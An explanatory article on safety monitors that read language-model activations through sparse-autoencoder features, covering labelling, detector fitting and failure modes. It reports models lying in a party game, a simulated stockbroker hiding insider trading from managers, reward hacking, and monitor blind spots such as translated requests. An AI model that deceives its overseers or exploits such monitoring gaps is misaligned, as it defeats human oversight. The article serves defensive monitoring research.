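# The interpretability cost of combining many sparse features in safety monitors

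## Monitoring a model through its internal features

A safety monitor for a language model is a separate, usually much smaller program that scores what users send to the model, or what the model writes back, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. An alert can stop the answer, or send the exchange to a slower, more careful check or to a human reviewer. Developers add monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not proved dependable, as people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusal. Most monitors read text, but a newer kind reads the model's activations, the numbers that the model computes inside one layer for each token (a word or a piece of one). Researchers can use a second network to rewrite these numbers as a list of features, each with a short readable label. A monitor can then track one feature or add up many of them with fitted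 weights. Adding up many features usually catches more harmful cases, but it makes alerts harder for the reviewer to explain.

Monitors that read activations already run in commercial products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes detectors for requests to help with cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind has since put detectors of this type into Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a system that screens every exchange with a small activation-based detector and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines such a detector with a text classifier. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Neither team uses readable features, so monitors that do use them need to offer some advantage over a simpler method that already works.

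### Why read activations as well as text

Cost is the plainest reason to monitor a model through its internal features. Kramár and colleagues point out that using a capable language model as a text monitor can double the cost of running a system. A detector that reads activations adds only a little arithmetic, because the model already computes the activations when it processes a prompt. The team's best detector did about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The difficulty was distribution shift, a difference between the data a detector is trained on and the data it is used on. Earlier designs trained on short prompts failed on long ones. The team's new designs handled long prompts but still struggled with jailbreaks.

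An activation monitor can also act earlier than one that judges finished answers. *Reward hacking* means gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of it often appeared in the activations while the visible text still looked harmless.

The more ambitious hope is that activations carry information that never reaches the text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read that, but future models may reason less legibly, or without words. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests part of this hope. Models answered questions with two possible answers and wrote no reasoning. Some prompts included a hint from the user or an instruction injected into a tool's output, and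 a monitor had to predict whether the hint or instruction had changed the answer. One monitor learned from the internal states of the original run. Others learned from the states that arose when the same model reprocessed a transcript that had been paraphrased, reformatted as a single message, or given an extra system prompt at the start.

The original-run monitor scored highest in every setting, but by no more than 0.014 over its strongest rival in AUROC (explained below), where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Its lead could be larger on examples where a paraphrase changed the model's behaviour. So for these tasks, the original run contains little information that a second pass over the transcript can't recover. The rival monitors still read activations of a kind, though, and the result doesn't affect the arguments about cost and timing. Cunningham and colleagues also found that a detector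 on activations and a classifier on text seemed to pick up different signals, and that combining them could be more robust than using either alone.

### From activations to features

A layer's activation for one token is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and most individual entries have no meaning a person could name. One entry (a neuron) may respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call *polysemanticity*. The usual explanation is *superposition*, meaning that the model represents more concepts than the vector has entries, so it has to represent them as overlapping directions.

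A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to separate those directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration on small language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The underlying mathematics of sparse coding is decades older, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

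Call the activation vector for one token $x$, with $n$ entries. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns it into a much longer vector $z$ with $m$ entries:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of $m$ offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$ on this token. A feature *fires* when its value is above zero. After training, nearly all the values are zero. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE with 512,000 features on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 64 of those features, or one in 8,000, fired on a token.

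The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from whichever features fired:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ has $n$ entries and is the direction for feature $i$, $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a fixed offset of the same length, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. A monitor that uses only $z$ cannot detect the remainder $x - \hat{x}$, the part of $x$ that the features fail to reconstruct.

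Training adjusts the matrices, directions and offsets to make the following loss small over many millions of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} |z_i|$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all feature values, weighted by the coefficient $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is zero, nothing favours using few features, while a very large $\lambda$ leaves few features active but makes the reconstruction poor. Training could also lower the second term without making anything sparser, by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this in their 2023 paper by holding the directions at a fixed length. The penalty also lowers the values of features that ought to be active. Some newer SAEs set the number of active features directly, as Tillman and Mossing did when they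 kept only the 64 largest values per token during training.

The SAE learns from unlabelled activations, and its loss has no term for harm or meaning. Researchers hope that sparsity will make the features readable as a by-product, but someone still has to find out what each one responds to.

### How a feature gets its label

When there are hundreds of thousands of features, another language model usually describes them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) present a typical pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran ten million tokens of web text through a model and its sparse autoencoder and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they then marked the firing tokens in 40 short passages and asked a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, for a brief description. They estimated the cost at about $200 per million features.

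The description is a guess, so it needs to be tested. A scoring model receives the label and some fresh passages and predicts the feature's behaviour on them. In *simulation* scoring, it predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. In *detection* scoring, it predicts only whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. In *fuzzing*, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the feature fires. Scores can be low. Among the first five features in one layer of the 2023 study, the label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55 on a simulation-type test, a label about legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that its predictions were negatively correlated with the real values.

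A feature's label depends heavily on which passages the labelling model sees. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest firings were precise but missed many of the weaker ones, while labels written from the whole range could be too broad to be informative. A detector with a low threshold will also raise alerts on weaker firings, which the precise labels describe worst.

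In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that the text corpus, the random draw of passages, the labelling model and the wording of the label, taken together, affected the scores more than the type of SAE did. On one small model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores. On most measures, the ten best-scoring features from one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best from another. Detection was the steadiest score and fuzzing the least reliable, although fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' comparison (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). Anyone who plans to base an alert on a single feature should therefore retest its label on their own kind of text.

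Feature labels can be improved. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had a language-model agent propose competing descriptions and test them on prompts designed for the purpose, which produced better labels than one-shot labeling. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic Regexes* that free-text labels are often vague and inconsistent, and replace them with a small structured language.

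In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) raise the deeper objection that a label of this kind describes when a feature fires, but not what changes in the model's computation when it does. Knowing when a feature fires is most of what one needs to raise an alert, but it is not enough to support a claim about what the model was doing.

### Measuring a detector

The standard rival to anything built on features is the dense probe, a linear classifier on the raw activations with no dictionary in between. It computes

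$$s = c + \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the $j$-th entry of the activation vector and the weights $v_j$ and the offset $c$ come from fitting to texts that people have marked as harmful or harmless. For a whole text, Kramár and colleagues' simplest version averages the token scores. The weights have no labels, and because the entries they multiply are polysemantic, there is little hope of writing any.

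Recall and the false-positive rate describe how well any detector works. *Recall*, or coverage, is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose a detector scores four harmful texts at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four harmful texts and one of the five harmless ones, so its recall is 0.75 and its false-positive rate is 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers recall to 0.5 and the false-positive rate to zero.

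*AUROC* does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. The nine texts make 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful text scores higher in 17 of them (the text at 0.6 scores below the one at 0.7, and the text at 0.3 scores below those at 0.7 and 0.4), so AUROC is 0.85. AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but a monitor in service runs at one threshold and sees far more harmless traffic than harmful. At a false-positive rate of 0.2, a million harmless exchanges produce 200,000 alerts. Anthropic's 0.05% is 500 flags per million exchanges of any kind. Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at flag rates that low.

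### One feature or a weighted sum

With features in hand, the simplest monitor picks one and sets a threshold $t$. This is a single-feature detector:

$$\text{alert if } z_i > t$$

A weighted combination scores many features at once:

$$\text{alert if } b + \sum_i w_i z_i > t$$

The weights $w_i$ and the offset $b$ are fitted to labelled examples. The product $w_i z_i$ is feature $i$'s *contribution* to the score of this text. A text has many tokens but a detector needs one value per feature, so both designs commonly keep each feature's highest value over all tokens (max-pooling).

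The single-feature detector, like the dense probe, is a linear classifier on raw activations. For the encoder given above and any threshold $t \geq 0$, a token has $z_i > t$ exactly when $e_i \cdot x + b_i > t$, where $e_i$ is row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_i$ is the matching offset. The two differ in where the direction comes from. Training fits a dense probe's direction to examples of harm, whereas SAE training produces $e_i$ without reference to the monitoring task, and somebody then describes it in words.

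That label makes an *atomic explanation* possible, an account of an alert that names one feature whose meaning a reviewer can state and check on its own. The term draws on *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), which argues that explanations should rest on units that need no further decomposition, each standing for one concept, with only a few active on any input. Suppose an alert comes from a feature labelled "mentions of dangerous pathogens". The reviewer looks at the token where the feature peaked and checks whether the label fits. If it doesn't, other passages where the feature fires will show what is wrong with the label. A hospital's infection-control notice would also trigger this detector, and the reviewer would see why immediately.

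Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features can be hard to interpret, although *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes them as highly monosemantic (having one meaning each). Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of the total activation were systematically harder to interpret and more redundant. A detector that uses a single feature can therefore give a simple explanation that is wrong.

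A weighted combination relies on the same imperfect features, and using many of them can make it harder to interpret. Tillman and Mossing got broadly their best results by combining about 1,000 features, but Zhang and Wang doubt that people can use a thousand-term explanation even when every term is clear. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, however, count feature-based classifiers as interpretable in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, because people can look up the texts that activate the heavily weighted features. They also call raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable where performance matters most.

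When a monitor uses many features instead of one, its scores may simply take longer for a reviewer to understand, and a list of the largest contributions would mostly solve that. A worse possibility is that the terms no longer have separate meanings. The weights are fitted together, so a feature's contribution may reflect the other features in the sum as much as what its own label describes.

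## Building a detector from one feature, and finding what it misses

A reviewer can check one feature more easily than a thousand, so it makes sense to start with one and see how well it does. The developer finds candidate features, picks one, sets its threshold, and reads the texts that make it fire. The developer then reads the harmful texts that it failed to flag. This last step matters because a feature's label is based on examples that make it fire, and those examples don't show what it ignores.

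### Finding candidates

The quick way to find a feature is to search the labels. Neuronpedia, a public website, lists labelled features for open models, and a search for "deception" or "falsehood" returns candidates. The developer doesn't need a collection of harmful texts, but has to trust the labels.

The other way is to compare how strongly each feature fires on harmful and harmless texts. If $z_{ji}$ is the value of feature $i$ on text $j$, the difference in means is

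$$\Delta_i = \left|\, \frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{harmful}} z_{ji} \;-\; \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{harmless}} z_{ji} \,\right|$$

for $N_1$ harmful and $N_0$ harmless texts. The developer computes $\Delta_i$ for every feature and keeps the largest. This takes labelled texts, but it makes no use of feature labels, so it can turn up a feature that nobody would have thought to search for.

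Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used this rule on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline ran on the front page. The team had first collected the datasets for other purposes, so the results are about classification in general more than about harm. They ran prompts of 5 to 1,024 tokens through Google's open model Gemma-2-9B, kept the last token's activations at layer 20, and turned these into features with public SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection. Each task had up to 1,024 training examples and at least 100 test examples.

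For each task, the team took the 128 features with the largest $\Delta_i$ from a dictionary of about 131,000 and tested each one alone. GPT-4o then wrote a label for the best one.

The second round of testing is needed because $\Delta_i$ depends on how large a feature's values are as well as on how often it fires. Suppose feature A has the value 40 on one harmful text in ten and zero on everything else, while feature B has the value 2 on every harmful text and zero on every harmless one. The difference in means is 4 for A and 2 for B, so A ranks first. But A misses 90% of the harmful texts (its AUROC is 0.55), and B misses none. Testing the shortlisted features one at a time ranks B first. The best of the 128 features will also look somewhat better than it is, so its score should come from texts that weren't used to choose it.

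The formula also ignores the sign of the difference, so the list can include a feature that fires mostly on *harmless* texts. When Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the best feature for telling whether a historical figure was male, they found one that fires on "references to female individuals". Its absence indicates a man when every text is about a man or a woman. A monitor using a feature that fires mostly on harmless texts would have to raise an alert whenever the feature did not fire, and most features don't fire on most texts.

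### Setting the threshold and reading what fires

The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, writes the expected cost per query as

$$C = p\,(1-R)\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1-p)\,F\,c_{\text{false}}$$

where $p$ is the share of queries that ought to raise an alert, $R$ is recall, $F$ is the false-positive rate, and the two $c$ terms are the costs of a miss and of a false alarm. The developer measures $R$ and $F$ at many thresholds and keeps the cheapest. Munigety's example is a customer-service system that sometimes confuses people's names, with assumed costs of \$50 for a miss and \$0.42 for a false alarm, and an assumed error rate of 2%. Running without a monitor costs \$1,000 per thousand queries. The best threshold brings that down to \$8.96. For a safety monitor $p$ is usually much smaller and a miss is much harder to price,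 but the formula at least forces someone to write the assumptions down.

Next the developer reads the texts that the detector flags, including the ones only just above the threshold. Neither the feature's label nor its score can replace this reading. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' cases, a feature reached an AUROC of 0.989 on a task about Italy and evidently fires on Italian things, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Anyone searching the labels for Italy would have missed this feature, and anyone who found it by its score but trusted the label would probably have discarded it.

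The other case is worse for a monitor. The task was to identify headlines published while Barack Obama was president, and the best feature, with an AUROC of 0.782, fires on "strings of numbers, often with mathematical notations". Nothing about the Obama years explains that. The feature most likely picked up a quirk of how the headlines were collected, so the detector would probably stop working on headlines from elsewhere. Such spurious features can help people find faults in a dataset, but that is a different job from monitoring. The feature's label revealed the problem here. A dense probe that relied on the same quirk would have had no label, although the team points out that people can also run a dense probe over ordinary text and read what it scores highly.

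### What a selection score leaves open

A large difference in means or a high AUROC shows that a feature's value correlates with harm in the collected texts. That is enough for raising alerts, as long as the traffic resembles those texts. But like a label, it doesn't establish what the feature does inside the model.

People often choose features by scoring how they vary with a behaviour, and then *intervene* on them, for example by setting a feature to zero (ablation) to suppress the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that, in general, such scores do not determine what the intervention will do. Ordinary prompts move the activations only in certain directions. Two models could give the same output on every prompt in the collection and still react differently when someone pushes the activations in a direction that no prompt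 had moved them. Any score computed from the prompts alone, whether a correlation, a difference in means or a probe weight, would be the same for both models. Telling the models apart requires extra information such as gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in the activations.

The gap is large in practice. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating the feature ranked first by one such score hardly changed this probability, whereas ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked that example after seeing their results, but the overall figures show the same pattern. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, when an ablation had any effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91–97% of cases and probe weights in 17–35%. Probe weights did worse than random guessing,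 possibly in part because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that fires earlier.

A reviewer can therefore report that a feature fired and that it usually fires on requests like this one, but would need an experiment to show that the model complied because of the feature.

### Ten detectors with a perfect score

Munigety took single features through every step from selection to monitoring on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that can run on a laptop. The model's task was to finish sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is the name that has appeared only once. He trained an SAE with 1,024 features on 2,000 of these prompts. For each of the 16 names in the prompts, he found at least one feature that fired strongly when that person was the recipient (average values of 30 to 52) and weakly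 when they were the giver (0 to 7).

He then treated ten of these features as monitors, each meant to detect when the model was about to name a particular person. He tested each on 50 prompts with that person as the recipient and 200 that did not contain the name. All ten reached an AUROC of 1.00, but the test was easy, since searching the text for the name would also have scored 1.00.

Munigety next changed the prompts in two ways, first by replacing the places and objects, then by rebuilding the sentence ("After Mary and Tom arrived at the shop, it was Tom who handed a book to"). AUROC stayed at 1.00 in both versions, and the monitors still caught every positive case. But the false-positive rate, averaged over five of the features, rose from 1% on the original prompts to 3% with the new words and 4% with the new sentence structure.

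These results are compatible because an AUROC of 1.00 means that *some* threshold separates the two groups of prompts perfectly, and the operator's current threshold may not do so. Someone tracking only AUROC would not notice that false alarms had quadrupled.

Munigety's ablation experiments fit Guo and colleagues' argument. With the new sentence structure, the features fired almost as strongly as before, but ablating one had less than half its earlier effect on the model's answer. Of the ten features, those that best separated recipient from giver tended to have the smallest effects (a correlation of −0.56, which is weak evidence with only ten points). The model was still right on 98% of prompts after he ablated fifteen such features together. So the model has other ways of reaching the answer, and Munigety warns that a monitor tied to one feature would miss cases where the model used those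 instead. His own monitors had no such misses, but all his prompts followed a couple of templates, and he had trained the SAE on one of them.

### Where the misses come from

The study's remaining test used eight names that the SAE had not seen in training. None of the ten monitored features was the most active for any of these names. Instead, one feature fired most strongly for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, another for Lucy and Emma, and a third for Peter and Paul. This is an example of *splitting*, in which an SAE spreads one concept over several narrower features. Each may detect its own part of the concept accurately, but a detector built on only one of them misses the rest. Munigety reports no AUROC for the new names, so it isn't clear how much worse the ten monitors would have performed on them.

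The rate of feature splitting is hard to generalize because it depends on how broad a concept the developer has in mind. A feature for pipe bombs works in a pipe-bomb detector but is far too narrow to detect weapons in general. The natural remedy is to add related features. Google DeepMind has compared detectors that use one feature with detectors that use many.

*Absorption* is harder to spot because the general feature exists and its label is roughly right, but the feature doesn't fire on some text the label covers. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a "math" feature that fails to fire on a text about algebra because a narrower "algebra" feature fires instead.

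The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to let a specific feature replace a general one. Suppose an algebra text produces the activation $x = d_M + d_A$, where $d_M$ and $d_A$ are perpendicular directions of length one for mathematics and algebra. If both features fire with the value 1, they reconstruct $x$ exactly and the penalty is $2\lambda$. But if the SAE gives the algebra feature the direction $(d_M + d_A)/\sqrt{2}$, that feature alone reconstructs $x$ exactly with the value $\sqrt{2}$, and the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$. Because algebra is always mathematics, the algebra feature can include the mathematics direction without making the reconstruction worse. The mathematics feature then doesn't fire on algebra texts, so a detector that uses only that feature will miss them all.

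Researchers usually measure absorption with a spelling test, where the right answer is clear. A feature for "starts with S" should fire on every word that starts with S. The test finds words where it doesn't and checks whether a seemingly unrelated feature carries the information instead. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) reports rates for unmodified models as the baseline for a study of model compression. The score for full absorption averaged 7.5% on Gemma-2-2B and 6.5% on Gemma-2-9B. It averaged 41.5% on Mistral-7B, but that average covers only three layers, and the SAEs came from a different source, so the model itself may not be the reason. On Gemma-2-2B, the score was 3.5% in the early layers and 13.7% in the late ones. These gaps are common enough to look for in a safety monitor, although spelling results are little help in estimating how often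 a "weapons" feature would have them.

A feature can also fail to fire on a text that fits its label, with no other feature obviously taking its place. Tian and colleagues define a feature's *sensitivity* as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that already make it fire. Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity, so the two sets of figures overlap. They give the example of a feature that looks like a good detector because all the texts collected from its firings are harmful requests. It may still miss other harmful requests, which wouldn't appear in that collection.

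The team measured a feature's sensitivity by collecting 15 short passages that made it fire and asking GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new ones like them. The score is the share of the new passages on which the feature fires. They left feature labels out of the prompt so that a bad label could not cause a low score. They tried this on an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Of 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (about 6%) fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

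To check whether the new passages were bad imitations, the team showed human raters 62 generated passages on which a feature had failed to fire, mixed with real firing examples and unrelated texts. The raters judged 79% of the 62 to be indistinguishable from the feature's firing examples, compared with 83% of the genuine examples, so the misses were mostly due to the features.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the six per cent figure. First, sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million, and a developer who wants a narrow, readable feature will tend to choose a large dictionary. Second, the method excludes features with fewer than 15 firing examples in two million tokens of ordinary text, and features that need a long context to fire. At a million features, these filters removed 79% of the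 dictionary, probably including features for rare and dangerous subjects.

A feature can also do well on this measure and still miss a whole class of texts. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks is to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A feature for "mentions of living rooms" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences. When the team had the phrase translated into 15 languages, the feature fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. New English passages modelled on its firing examples would not have revealed this, and its label doesn't indicate that it works better in English.

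The team also considered whether irrelevant features had caused the drop. Their original detector used eight features, including one labelled "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Using only the living-room feature improved AUROC on the French text by just 0.024, so most of the loss came from that feature, even though it had seemed to be the right one. This is a serious weakness in a safety monitor, since translating a request is one of the easiest changes a user can make.

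A developer can get some idea of why the detector missed a text by checking which features did fire on it. If a narrower feature related to the chosen one fired, the cause is probably splitting or absorption, and adding that feature to the detector may help. If nothing related fired, the chosen feature may be insensitive, or the information may lie in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, where none of its features can detect it.

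### Features labelled "deception"

The feature many safety researchers would most want is one that fires when a model lies. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested features whose labels suggested they did roughly this. They adapted a party game in which players with secret loyalties try to get elected. The model reads a made-up record of five rounds and the start of a sixth, in which it is the secret leader of the Fascist side and has just been nominated for president. The other players ask whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. It will probably lose the game if it answers truthfully, but may win if it lies. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

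The team then ran examples of these lies through a Gemma Scope SAE for a Gemma 2 model and checked features they had found by searching the labels. The features labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not fire in most of the examples. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. The same features mostly failed on examples from an earlier study in which a simulated stockbroker hid its insider trading from its managers.

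DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that the labels may be wrong, or that lying may depend on many features at once. It also seems plausible, and simpler, that the features respond to text about deception, and that their labels led people to expect them to detect lying. The labels come from passages of ordinary text, and a passage that suggests the label "deception and betrayal" is likely to be *about* deception. When a model says "I am a Liberal" and it isn't, the sentence doesn't mention deception.

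The evidence is thin. The paper gives no firing rates, so readers can't calculate recall or a false-positive rate. Each model played between 2 and 30 games. The prompt told the models to play ruthlessly to win, which makes the lies less spontaneous, although a lie detector should still catch them. The researchers had no computing budget and call the findings preliminary. The study does show that a feature with "deception" in its label can stay inactive during a plain lie, so anyone planning to use such a feature should first test it on lies.

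The same team also tried choosing features by their difference in means. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared the responses in which it made the trade with those in which it refused. This time the features separated the two groups, at least in the team's plots (they report no detector accuracy). The features that separated them best had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data", "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns". DeLeeuw and colleagues take this as a sign that SAEs work better in structured settings like finance. But a response that places a trade will naturally contain quantities and order details that a refusal won't, so a detector built on the first of those features might flag every trade, legal or not. Including lawful trades among the harmless texts would show whether it does.

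## Fitting a weighted combination of many features

When one feature misses harmful texts that other features fire on, a developer can use several features together. The monitor could raise an alert whenever any feature passes its own threshold. This quickly increases coverage, but each added feature also adds false alarms. Developers therefore usually fit a weight for each feature and set one threshold for the weighted sum.

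### Why several narrow features catch more

Take an invented example. A developer wants to detect harassment and finds four narrow features, which fire on insults aimed at a person, on threats, on sexual remarks, and on calls for others to join in. Alone, they have recalls of 55%, 30%, 25% and 15%. If the misses are independent, so that one feature's miss tells us nothing about another's, the share of harassing texts that all four miss is

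$$0.45 \times 0.70 \times 0.75 \times 0.85 \approx 0.20$$

and an "any of them" rule reaches a coverage of about 80%. Now suppose that each feature wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless texts. In the worst case, no two features flag the same harmless text and the rates add up.

| Features in use | Coverage | False-positive rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | 55.0% | 0.05% |
| and threats | 68.5% | 0.10% |
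| and sexual remarks | 76.4% | 0.15% |
| and calls to join in | 79.9% | 0.20% |

On a million harmless texts, the four features together can produce 2,000 false alarms, compared with 500 from the first feature alone. The fourth feature adds 3.5 percentage points of coverage and up to 500 of those false alarms.

In practice, misses are rarely independent. If the four features split from one broader concept, each may catch what the others miss, and coverage could be well above 80%. If they all fire on the same texts, coverage stays at 55%. All four might miss a translated message.

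A weighted sum makes better use of the same features. Suppose each feature's own threshold is 10. A harassing message has the value 7 for insults and 6 for threats, so the "any of them" rule misses it. A harmless book review that quotes one nasty line has the value 11 for insults and zero for the rest, so the rule flags it. If the detector instead multiplies each value by 0.1, adds the results and raises an alert above 1.2, the message scores 1.3 and is flagged, while the review scores 1.1 and is not. Weights can also be negative, so a feature for literary criticism could lower the review's score further. Because the sum has only one threshold, the developer can set it to hold the false-positive rate at 0.05% however many features are included. Coverage at that rate might be above or below 80%, and the developer would need labelled data to find out.

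### The fitting procedure

The developer starts with labelled texts and the value of every feature on every token. The first step is max-pooling, which keeps each feature's highest value in a text. If $z_{jti}$ is the value of feature $i$ on token $t$ of text $j$, the pooled value is

$$m_{ji} = \max_t z_{jti}$$

Next, the developer computes the difference in means $\Delta_i$ from these pooled values and keeps the $k$ features with the largest $\Delta_i$. Ranking comes after pooling because a feature that separates the classes well at the last token may separate them badly after pooling. Tillman and Mossing used this order. They cut the list partly because fitting a weight for every feature was slow. A shorter list also leaves fewer features that match the labels by chance.

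The ranking still favours features with large values. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, correct for this by dividing the difference by the spread within each class:

$$s_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{harmful}} - \mu_i^{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma_i^{\text{harmful}} + \sigma_i^{\text{harmless}}}$$

Here $\mu$ is a feature's mean over one class of texts and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Feature A in the earlier example fired on only one harmful text in ten but ranked first, with a difference in means of 4. Its standard deviation on harmful texts is 12, so its $s_i$ is only 0.33. The formula keeps the sign of the difference in means, so features that fire mostly on harmless texts rank at the bottom. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026), a study of topic monitoring, includes a similar rule, the F-statistic, among several ways of choosing 150 features per layer.

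All these rules score each feature separately, so the top 20 could all be variants of "insults", with the first feature for threats far down the list. A developer who sees this can increase $k$ or leave the choice of features to the next step.

That step is logistic regression, which turns the score $s_j = b + \sum_i w_i m_{ji}$ into a probability of harm, $1/(1+e^{-s_j})$. Write $y_j = 1$ for a harmful text and $y_j = -1$ for a harmless one. Over $N$ training texts, the fit makes this quantity as small as possible:

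$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_j s_j}\right) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The first term is small when harmful texts score high and harmless ones score low. The second term is an L1 penalty on the detector's weights, the same kind of penalty that keeps features sparse in an SAE.

The L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Suppose moving a weight from zero by a tiny distance $\delta$ in the better direction would lower the first term by $g\delta$. The move also adds $\lambda\delta$ to the penalty, so it lowers the total only if $g$ is larger than $\lambda$. With $g = 0.03$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the weight stays at zero. An L2 penalty adds $\lambda w^2$ instead. With the same values and $\delta = 0.01$, the move lowers the first term by about 0.0003 and adds 0.000005 to the penalty, so the weight moves. With L2, nearly every weight ends up slightly away from zero.

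The value of $g$ depends on the errors left by the rest of the sum. If a feature fires on the same texts as one already in the sum, adding it would correct few errors, so its weight often stays at zero. This limits the number of features in the detector, but it also means a weight of zero doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant.

The penalty also depends on each feature's scale. A feature with values around 2 needs a weight 20 times as large as one with values around 40 to have the same effect, so its penalty is 20 times as large. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a detector for harmful prompts that avoids this by first dividing each feature by its root-mean-square value on the training texts. The detector's penalty is mostly L1 with a small L2 part, a mixture called an elastic net. The L2 part tends to spread weight across near-duplicate features,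 whereas L1 alone might keep only one of them, chosen almost arbitrarily.

### Choosing k and the threshold

More features and a weaker penalty always fit the training texts at least as well, so the developer has to choose $k$ and $\lambda$ on held-out texts. Tillman and Mossing varied the two settings together because a strong penalty can discard most of a long list of features. If a prompt is in the training set and a paraphrase of it is in the held-out set, the detector will look better than it is. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* describes a split that keeps near-duplicates and all variants of a prompt in the same set.

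A developer who cares about readability can favor small detectors at this stage. The same study selects the penalty with the best held-out AUROC, but prefers a sparser detector if its AUROC is within 0.002 of the best. *ESSI* (2026), which studies features of image models, uses a looser rule. It keeps the smallest number of features $k$, up to 64, that gives at least 95% of the held-out accuracy of a detector that uses every feature.

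For a safety monitor, requiring only 95% of the full detector's accuracy is too lenient. If the full detector is right 98% of the time, the rule allows one that is right 93.1% of the time, which raises the error rate from 2% to 6.9%. It would be better to compare recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

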